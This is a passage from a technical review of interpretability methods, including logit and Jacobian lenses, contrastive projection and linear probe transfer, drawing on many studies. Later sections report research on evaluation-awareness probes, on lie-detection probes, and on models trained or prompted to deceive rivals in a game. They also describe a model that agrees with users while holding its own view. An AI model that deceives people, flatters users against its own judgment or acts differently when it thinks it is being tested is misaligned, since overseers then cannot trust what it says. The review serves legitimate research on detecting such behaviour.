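Gurnee and colleagues had reported the same ordering in Claude, where the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because the J-lens is meant to find intermediate concepts. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also cautions against treating J-lens readings as next-token predictions, because they show what the model could go on to say. The main GPT-2 result therefore doesn't contradict the original claim.

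A second test on GPT-2 is harder to dismiss because it covered the tokens one to five places further on, where the J-lens might be expected to do well, since it averages over effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. But this test also measures how well each lens predicts what comes next in a particular text, and neither test looked for known intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger models and left smaller ones as an open question.

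The J-lens has some independent support at a larger scale. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen3.6-27B. He wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request, and in it he finds the comparison between lenses persuasive and says he would choose the J-lens over the logit lens in practice. The evidence so far favors the J-lens for finding intermediate concepts in large models, and the logit lens or tuned lens for tracking the next-token prediction.

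In the GPT-2 experiments, the J-lens scored best at 7 of the 11 layers when only the largest 1 percent of the entries in $J_\ell$ were kept. But across all 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of just nine tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often good guesses, so a lens can score well while barely responding to the prompt. Such a lens would show agreement on nearly every matched pair.

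### The language of the fitting text

Both newer lenses depend on the text used to fit them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted each Jacobian lens for Ministral-3-8B on 100 web texts, either all English or all Chinese. It then applied pairs of lenses to the same hidden states, taken from the last token of 80 prompts, and counted how often the two lenses' top tokens differed.

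| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. The rates were about the same with 300 texts per lens as with 100, so the disagreement isn't due to too little text.

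In many of these disagreements, the lenses give translations of the same word. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English gave "London" at layer 26, and the lens fitted on Chinese gave the Chinese word for London from the same state. So if a lens was fitted on English, an English top token in the middle layers is weak evidence that the model is working in English. This objection doesn't apply to the English readings that Wu and colleagues found for Chinese text, because they used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted on any text.

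He and colleagues' own method, Sparse Readout Prism, looks beneath the top tokens for what they have in common. It writes each token's unembedding vector as a combination of a few shared directions, or features:

$$w_v=\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i+r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average unembedding vector, $d_i$ is a feature, $z_{v,i}$ is the weight of that feature in token $v$'s unembedding vector, and $r_v$ is the remainder. If $\tilde h$ is the state after the lens and normalization, feature $i$ contributes $z_{v,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h)$ to the token's score. The same feature contributed most to the scores of both "London" and its Chinese equivalent. Across all cases where the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens 44 percent of the time in Qwen and about 60 percent in Ministral.

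Translation explains only part of the disagreement, however. Across the contributions of all features, the cosine averaged about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 between two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language. Anyone comparing two prompts should at least use the same fitted lens for both. If the prompts are in different languages, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a lens fitted on each language in turn and check whether the result holds.

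### Reading the difference between two prompts

Tuomi's contrastive projection applies the unembedding to the difference between the two prompts' states:

$$\Delta_\ell=W\,(h^A_\ell-h^B_\ell)$$

Subtracting state B from state A cancels out whatever they share. The highest-scoring tokens describe what A has and B lacks, and the lowest-scoring ones describe the reverse. For "The hot dog was" minus "The cold dog was", the top tokens in Phi-2 included "delicious", "flavor" and "crispy", and the bottom ones included "grooming" and "Paw".

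The subtraction keeps every difference between the prompts, including unintended ones, so the pair has to match closely. The position also matters, because the token there strongly affects the state. Tuomi compared "reading the novel and found it extremely dull" with "watching the lecture and found it extremely dull". When both prompts ended in "dull", the difference gave words such as "literary" and "lectures" from the early layers on. Changing "dull" to "boring" in one prompt raised the length of the layer-1 difference from 3–5 to about 30, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" filled the list until the last few layers.

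The predicted next token can obscure other content in the same way. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", Phi-2 predicts "is" for both prompts. Subtracting one late-layer state from the other cancels that shared prediction, and the difference gives words about places for one prompt and words about money for the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the difference gives mostly cities and currencies.

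Tuomi tested four contrasts in five Pythia-410M networks with different starting weights, and the top-ten token lists had an average overlap of only 0.08. The intended distinction was more stable. In all 20 combinations of network and contrast, words for the intended concept scored higher on the difference than words for its opposite. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four contrasts end on the word that differs, such as "hot" and "cold", so a positive result there may reflect little more than the token the model has just read. Still, it is safer to choose the test words in advance than to interpret whichever tokens rank highest.

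Contrastive projection is better at describing a difference between two states than at showing that the difference matters. Different prompts almost never produce identical states, so the subtraction always returns some list of tokens, and Tuomi selected the published examples from several hundred readings. A readable difference also doesn't necessarily affect the answer. The hot-dog contrast included a difference in temperature, but adding that difference to the cold-dog state did not make Phi-2 any more likely to predict food. Adding edibility and removing the sense of a pet together produced almost all of the change in its prediction.

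The logit lens can also miss information that a state contains. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, when the lens was applied to the difference between the states at "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog", the highest-ranked food word was only 60th. Yet a linear probe trained on other nouns classified "dog" as food in "hot dog" and as an animal in "cold dog", with near certainty.

### Counts that the lens can't find

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives a more extensive example of information that a probe can recover and the lens can't. Garcia gave Qwen3-8B short passages and asked how many cats each mentioned, then averaged the hidden states over the tokens that named the animals and trained a linear probe to predict the count. The probe's R-squared, the share of the variation in counts that it explained, reached 0.997.

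The logit lens did far worse on the same averaged states. Even with its output restricted to the numbers 1 to 20, its top-ranked number was correct at most 23.4 percent of the time. The passages used six different counts equally often, so always guessing the same one of them would have been correct about 17 percent of the time.

The averaged states may make the probe look better than it should. No single position in the model holds such an average, and the number of states averaged depends on how many animals the passage mentions. The probe already reached 0.977 at layer 0, before the model could have done much counting. Comparing the methods at the last token avoids this problem. On a similar set of prompts with counts from 1 to 9, the rounded prediction of a last-token probe at layer 2 was right 96 percent of the time. The lens did best at layer 26, where it was right 41.6 percent of the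 time, and the model's own output was right 38.6 percent of the time.

Garcia traces the gap to the direction in which the model stores the count. The absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the unembedding vectors for numbers averaged 0.016, about the same as for random directions. Retraining only the nine unembedding vectors for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among those digits. This didn't change the hidden states, so they must already have contained information about the count that the original vectors didn't pick up.

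A prompt with three cats and one with eight could have the same logit lens reading at a layer where a probe easily distinguishes them.

### Early-layer agreement and disagreement

Agreement between early-layer readings is very weak evidence of similarity unless the lens can detect the relevant difference at that layer. Researchers can test this with pairs that they know differ in the property under study, such as passages with three and eight cats, read at the same layer and position. If those readings agree too, agreement on the matched pair is uninformative. If the lens separates the known pairs but not the matched pair, that is some evidence that the matched prompts' states are alike in that property, at least in the part the lens can read.

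If the logit lens gives different readings for two states, the states must differ, because the same state always gives the same reading. But different prompts nearly always produce different states anyway. The difference in readings is informative if it involves plausible answers rather than filler or copies of the input, continues into later layers, and occurs more often than it does after harmless edits.

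In Han and colleagues' paraphrase results for Mistral-7B, the top tokens for newly wrong pairs first differed at layer 9.1 of 32 on average, or 28 percent of the way through. Gurnee and colleagues found readings from that part of the network mostly unintelligible in Claude. If Mistral is similar, many of those first differences were between meaningless tokens. They may still help to predict errors, but they don't show that the model had begun to favor a different answer by layer 9.

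Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. The logit lens clearly failed to read Garcia's counts in early layers. The probe could read them at layer 2, but the lens's accuracy at the last token began to rise only at layer 22. So when the lens's readings of two prompts first differ at some layer, the model's internal representations of them may have begun to differ at a much earlier layer.

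## Training a probe on one kind of prompt and testing it on another

The logit lens uses the model's existing readout, so it can miss information stored in other directions, as it did with Garcia's counts. A linear probe instead learns its readout from labeled examples. If the probe works on held-out prompts of the same kind, the property is readable from the representations of such prompts, but this doesn't show whether the probe works on other kinds. To compare two kinds of prompt, a researcher trains the probe on one kind and tests it on the other without retraining.

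Suppose the property is whether the model agrees with a statement in the prompt. In prompts of kind A, the user asks for an argument in favor of the statement, and in prompts of kind B, the user asks for advice about it.

1. Label every prompt of both kinds, here as "agrees" or "disagrees".
2. Run the prompts and save the hidden states at the same layer and at matching positions, such as the last token of the statement.
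3. Fit a probe on the states from kind A.
4. Freeze the probe and score the states from kind B.
5. Repeat in the other direction, training on B and testing on A.
6. Train a separate probe on B and test it on held-out B prompts.

The last step measures how well a probe trained on B can detect the property in B. An AUROC of 0.75 for the transferred probe is poor if B's own probe reaches 0.99, but close to the best available if it reaches only 0.77.

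### Fitting the probe

The most common choice is a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum of the state's coordinates into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ to minimize the prediction error on $n$ labeled states, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

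Here $y_i$ is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A state may have 4,000 coordinates and the training set only a few hundred prompts, so many weight vectors can classify the training set perfectly. The penalty favors one with small weights. Researchers often standardize the coordinates first, so that the penalty applies equally to all of them. In a transfer test, they have to compute the means and standard deviations on A and use the same values on B. Recomputing them on B would make the test easier by removing the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

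A difference-of-means probe needs no optimization. Its direction runs from the average state of one class to the average state of the other, and the threshold usually lies halfway between them:

$$w=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad b=-\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

In the Yes/No model, suppose prompts of kind A give the states (10, 1, 0) for "Yes" and (10, −1, 0) for "No", and prompts of kind B give (−10, 1, 0) and (−10, −1, 0). The probe fitted on A has direction (0, 2, 0) and intercept 0. It scores "Yes" at 2 and "No" at −2 on both kinds, so it transfers perfectly, although the two "Yes" states have a cosine similarity of −0.98.

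### Accuracy, AUROC and a shifted threshold

Now suppose kind B also adds 3 to the second coordinate of every state. The probe's scores on B become 8 for "Yes" and 4 for "No". Both are above the threshold of zero, so the probe labels every state "Yes" and its accuracy is 50 percent. Its AUROC is still 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and every "Yes" still scores above every "No".

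Shifts like this are common. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that a threshold tuned on one style of medical writing doesn't carry over to another, even where the AUROC does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in another.

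Moving the threshold to 6 would restore perfect accuracy in the example, though choosing 6 requires some information about B. Moving the threshold can't help when the probe's scores put the prompts in the wrong order. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) trained probes on one safety benchmark for models that read images and text, then tested them on another. A threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms on the first benchmark gave up to 79.5 percent on the second. Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to about 5 percent, but the probes then caught only 6 to 14 percent of unsafe cases on average, compared with 34 to 89 percent for probes trained on the second benchmark. The transferred probes had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67.

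AUROC has its own weakness, which is that it flattens out near 1. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages of the two classes are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Separations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92, 0.983 and 0.998. Two probes that both score above 0.98 may therefore separate the classes quite differently.

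### The transfer matrix

When there are several kinds of prompt, researchers arrange the results in a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal cells contain each probe's result on the kind of prompt it was trained on, and the other cells contain its results on the other kinds. A transfer result is most fairly compared with the diagonal cell in its column, because both use the same test set.

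Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built a 25-by-25 matrix with one row for each reasoning task. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write out step-by-step reasoning, then copied the hidden state at each token of that reasoning into a run that asked for the answer directly. A state counted as "recovering" if the direct run then answered correctly. They trained probes to predict from the state alone whether it was recovering.

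In Llama, the average AUROC was 0.84 on a probe's own task and 0.66 on other tasks. In Qwen, the averages were 0.80 and 0.63. Transfer was above chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks in each model, but the drop in AUROC was large. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to a separation of about 1.4 standard deviations and 0.66 to about 0.6, so the Llama probes lost more than half of the separation on other tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the tasks share part of the distinction. Arithmetic shared the least with the other tasks.

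Mehrafarin and Konstas put all the states from a question in the same set, either training or test. Each Llama question supplied about 185 states, one per token, and states from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated. With a random split, the same questions would appear in both sets, and the probe could score well by recognizing them. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position in the reasoning, since early states recover the answer more often. These controls transferred at only 0.52 and 0.51, so position explains little of the result.

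Leakage is easier to overlook when the two kinds of prompt are framings of the same questions. A probe tested on a question in framing B has already been trained on that question in framing A, often with the same label. The test questions should be left out of training in every framing.

### Different weights, similar scores

It is tempting to skip the transfer test, train one probe on each kind of prompt, and compute the cosine between their weight vectors. But the weights don't necessarily point in the direction along which the classes differ. Suppose a state has two coordinates,

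$$h=(y+3n,\;n)$$

where $y$ is the property, 0 or 1, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The class averages differ by (1, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −3), because $(y+3n)-3n=y$. It uses the second coordinate only to cancel the noise in the first. The cosine between the weights and the class difference is just 0.32, although the probe is perfect.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found the same thing in their probes. They computed each probe's activation pattern, which records how strongly every coordinate varies together with the probe's score:

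$$a=\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$$

In the example, this pattern points along (1, 0). In the real models it nearly matched the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weight vectors were far from it, with median cosines of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also depended more than the patterns did on which questions were in the training set. Across the five versions of each probe, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. So the states separated along a stable direction that the weights did not reliably indicate.

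Weights can also differ in directions where the states barely vary. If a third coordinate is always zero, the weights (1, −3, 5) and (1, −3, −5) give every state the same score, but their cosine is −0.43. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test states:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

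This quantity, the Mahalanobis cosine, is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test states. For probes that separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent.

A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested more models, layers and properties. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93 percent of the variation, except with difference-of-means probes, where it explained 79 percent. The ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 percent, on a set of general language tasks. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires labeled prompts of kind B to train the second probe, and with those labels one can measure the transfer directly, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for replacing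 the test.

### Agreement with a user's view in three framings

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) used probe transfer in *Advising or Convincing?* to study whether a model forms its own view on a contested question even when its answer doesn't show one. They first made each model choose a side on 220 questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and the authority of AI. They then presented each side in three framings. In the advocacy framing, the user asks for an argument for that side. In the other two, the user leans towards that side and asks for help thinking the question through. Someone has asked the user the question in the hypothetical framing, while the user faces the decision in the advice framing.

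Pradhan and colleagues trained logistic probes at every layer of Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B to predict whether the side in the prompt is the one the model chose. They recorded states at the last token of the stated view and at the token where the response begins, so the probe couldn't use the model's reply. Ministral almost always went along with the user on policy questions, but a probe trained and tested on those questions was 88 percent accurate at identifying the model's own side, against a baseline of 53 percent. The paper also plots transfer curves for all six ordered pairs of framings and reports that a probe trained on one framing works on the other two.

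The fitted directions were also similar across framings. They differed across the five subject areas, though the probes still transferred. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models compute the same judgment in every framing, and that the framing determines how much that judgment affects the answer. When they shifted Qwen's internal states away from the side it favored, its answers in the hypothetical framing switched sides on average, while its answers in the advocacy framing barely changed.

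Two of the three framings, hypothetical and advice, use prompts that end with "I am leaning toward the following view", the view itself and "Help me think this through". The text around the probed positions is therefore almost identical, so transfer between these two framings is a weak test. Transfer to and from advocacy is more informative because the advocacy prompt asks for something quite different. Each framing has only one template, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track a general assistant persona.

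### Emotions with and without emotion words

A probe for grief may detect grief or just the word "devastated". *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests this with 80 texts that name or plainly signal an emotion and 96 short scenes that convey one without emotion words. One scene describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn nearby. Both sets cover the same eight emotions, and the probes had to identify which emotion a text conveyed. Keeman tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The table gives AUROCs at the best layer.

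| Model | Trained with words, tested without | Own probe, without words | Trained without words, tested with | Own probe, with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.809 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.925 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.927 | 0.988 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
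| Gemma-2-9B base | 0.943 | 0.989 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

In every model, probes trained on the scenes worked better on the texts with emotion words than probes trained on those texts worked on the scenes. Keeman concludes that the two kinds of text share an emotion representation, that the scenes give a purer version of it, and that probes trained on emotion words rely partly on the words themselves.

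The asymmetry is smaller than it looks because the scenes are harder to classify, even for probes trained on them. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, the probe transferred to the scenes scores 0.124 below the scenes' own probe, and the probe transferred to the other set scores 0.075 below that set's own probe. In the instruction-tuned 8B model, the shortfalls are nearly equal, at 0.056 and 0.050. The paper reports both 0.925 and 0.904 for the same 8B transfer, so gaps of 0.02 may not be meaningful. The evidence for a purer signal is reasonable in the 1B models and weak in most of the larger ones.

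The overall transfer is harder to dismiss. Even the worst result, 0.809, is far above chance, and a probe that recognized only emotion words would have found almost none in the scenes. However, the sets are small, and Keeman wrote all the scenes without having other people check which emotion each one conveys.

### Preferences under different personas

In the studies of advice and emotion, a label such as "grief" means the same thing for both kinds of prompt. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied task preferences, where the correct value depends on the persona. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time, first as its ordinary assistant persona and then under prompts that told it to be, for example, a mathematician, a slacker or an evil character. From these choices they calculated each task's utility under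 each persona, a number that is higher for tasks the persona prefers.

The probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts the utility from the state at the end of the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual utilities, so adding the same constant to every prediction doesn't change the score. The correlation was 0.87 on new tasks under the assistant persona.

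A probe could seem to transfer just because two personas like similar tasks. Gilg and colleagues therefore compared each result with the correlation between the two personas' utilities, which is roughly what a probe would achieve by predicting the first persona's preferences regardless of the prompt. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. When they applied the assistant's probe to states from the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. So the probe was picking up something that had changed with the persona, though its predictions accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in those utilities.

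All 42 transfers between the seven personas beat this baseline, with an average correlation of about 0.44. This would have been hard to predict from the probes' weight vectors, which had an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. For each pair of personas, the correlation often depended on which one the probe was trained on, with a median gap of 0.19 between the two directions. A probe's accuracy on its own persona also did not reliably predict how well it transferred. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate on its own persona but transferred best, and the slacker's was the most accurate but transferred worst.

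Gilg and colleagues conclude that the prompted personas share some preference information but don't represent their preferences in exactly the same way, and their results justify that caution. When a probe trained on one of the six non-assistant personas was tested on another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total of 2,000 tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, which would make sense if the extra variety helped the probe pick up what the personas share. In a larger Qwen model fine-tuned to be sadistic, transfer to and from the ordinary assistant was close to zero.

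### The case for probe transfer

The best reason to use probe transfer is that it tests for a specific property. A successful transfer shows that one fixed readout recovers that property from both states, whereas a high cosine similarity doesn't identify what the states have in common. The states can differ in every other way, and they usually do differ a lot when the prompts have different wording or framing.

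Keeman found that in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, texts from the two sets had an average cosine of 0.956 when they conveyed the same emotion and 0.958 when they conveyed different ones. Cosine therefore did not separate emotions across the two kinds of text, but the probes transferred with AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.956. In four of the six models, the states clustered more by type of text than by emotion. These cosines are uncorrected, and subtracting a mean state might have revealed some of the difference between emotions, but the probes detected it without a separate correction.

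Probes also avoid Cain's objection to cosines, because their weights can adjust to a linear change of coordinates. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only small families of probes that can still adjust when the change may also include a shift. Linear probes are the simplest useful case. They also show that for probes to transfer between two models, only the parts of the states that the probes use need to correspond. A change of coordinates doesn't affect which scores linear probes can produce, but it can change which probe training selects, because a penalty on large weights depends on the coordinates.

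## What success and failure of probe transfer leave open

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training prompts. If the format of the prompts always changes with the label, the probe may learn the format instead of the property the labels mark, and you can't tell this from its training score.

Suppose every hidden state has two coordinates,

$$h=(y,\;3f)$$

where $y$ is the label and $f$ is the format. Both are +1 or −1, and format has three times as large an effect on the state. In the training prompts, format always equals label, so the only states are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The difference of means points along (1, 3), and the probe's score for any state is proportional to $y+9f$.

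| Test prompts | Scores when $y=1$ | Scores when $y=-1$ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format equals label | 10 | −10 | 100% | 1 |
| Format reversed | −8 | 8 | 0% | 0 |
| Format balanced | 10 and −8 | 8 and −10 | 50% | 0.75 |

The first coordinate gives the label perfectly in all three rows, but the transfer results range from perfect to completely inverted. In the last row, the sign of the score depends only on the format, although the AUROC of 0.75 looks like partial transfer of the property. The AUROC is above 0.5 because the label still moves the score a little within each format, and it would be 1 if computed separately for each format.

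Training on all four combinations of label and format solves the problem, because the difference of means then points along (1, 0). Deleting the second coordinate before training also works. Both remedies require the researcher to have thought of format.

### Probes for test prompts

Real models show the same failure. To build a probe for whether a prompt looks like a test, researchers usually contrast benchmark questions with messages from real users, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated format from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and its real-use prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Another model rewrote some of these messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The free-text tests were opening lines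 from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table shows what share of each group the layer 24 probes labeled as tests.

| Prompts | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from test dialogues | Free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

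With the usual training, the probe classified the two training groups almost perfectly and got nearly everything in the other two wrong. Length doesn't explain this, since the study matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone doesn't explain it either, since the probe labeled almost none of the user messages as tests when they were in formal academic prose but kept their free structure.

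The success of the second probe is less conclusive. It was trained on examples from all four groups, in which ShareGPT content is always real use and benchmark content is always a test, so it could have learned to recognize what ShareGPT users write about. An opening line from a dialogue is also a poor substitute for a test in free text, and the study calls it an approximation. Neither probe labeled any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although those prompts are meant for testing.

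Models can make the same mistake when they judge whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested such judgments on the same four groups of prompts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts, and the best model reached 0.622. Probes in that study kept an AUROC above 0.98 even under rewrites that pushed the models' own judgments below chance. The hidden states therefore still separated the two classes, but the AUROC doesn't show which difference between them the probes had found.

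### The wording of a framing

Even with the format under control, a researcher has to choose some wording for "this is a test". To measure how much the wording matters, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six test framings and six real-use framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each. Each pair gave one difference-of-means direction.

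Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749. A researcher who checked a direction by resampling tasks would therefore think it extremely reliable, even though a different wording would have given quite a different direction. About 27 percent of the directions' variance was shared by all framings, and the rest came mostly from the particular test or real-use wording.

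This matters for studies that use such probes to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Two published studies had found opposite trends. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC lay from 0.5 at the best layer, on a fixed set of 400 prompts, and correlated this score with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. One test framing gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 when paired with three different real-use framings. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and both published trends fell within the range of these correlations.

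The wording seems to have a real effect on the trend. Some change of sign is unsurprising, because correlations across four models are very noisy. But the slopes were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring prompts, and both signs appeared again in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. Averaging over more tasks wouldn't remove this effect, but averaging over more wordings would help. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs at least nine or ten wordings.

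Word choice was also a confound in the 400 scoring prompts. A simple classifier that used only which words appeared in a prompt, and no hidden states, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also rebuilt one published probe with randomly flipped labels, which removed any information about testing from its direction. Across four models and two prompt layouts, the scores of these directions averaged 70 to 116 percent of the published scores.

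Closely matching the training prompts solves only part of this problem. The 16 matched pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* are only one set of wordings. The study then evaluated the probe on real chats from WildChat and on three benchmarks, where format and purpose are again correlated.

### Confounds that survive transfer

A confound present in both kinds of prompt leads to perfect transfer, as in the first row of the example. This may have happened in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), which used a probe to detect lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Nyoma trained it on lies and honest answers about 12 facts in one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on each of the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject.

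However, every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the game rather than the lying. Nyoma acknowledges this and suggests training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, which mostly encode wording. This is also consistent with the probe detecting a surface difference. When Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, using representations that allow comparison across models, the mean AUROC was 0.821, which is lower but more informative than the perfect scores.

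Sometimes the confound is a second meaning of the label. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit is always the required answer, so a probe trained on these prompts to detect the truth is identical to one trained to detect the required answer.

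On rival prompts the two labels are opposites, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}=1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}}$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally prompts then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts recovered the true bit from the same hidden states with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who thought of the first probe as a truth probe might miss this and conclude that the training had taught the model to hide or invert the truth.

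That second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled lies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be finding a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This suggests that the probe can also find a value the model inferred, though the model in that version lied to rivals much less consistently.

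The game also shows that a probe can score well on the kind of cases it was trained on and still fail on others. Jayabahu wrote 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B in different ways to deceive rivals. Probes trained separately on each prompt's ally cases had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival cases. A single probe, trained on the first prompt and then kept fixed, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14. For one of those 14 prompts, both probes scored perfectly on ally cases, but on rival cases the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

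Much of the apparent difference between system prompts therefore came from refitting the probe. But a fixed probe isn't always better. Probes trained on the game with a stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the version with an inferred bit, where newly trained probes reached 1.000. Results from both fixed and newly trained probes are worth reporting when a study compares several prompts.

### What the probe could have learned by itself

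Researchers worried about what probes measure long before applying them to test prompts or deception. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe finds a property in the hidden states or learns to work it out from something simpler, such as the identity of the word.

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. Nothing in the language model could encode these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They measured it on ELMo's first layer.

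| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have done nearly as well by memorizing. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe's 71.2 percent accuracy shows that they can memorize a lot too.

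*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. This makes the size of the selectivity hard to interpret, though a selectivity near zero is still a warning.

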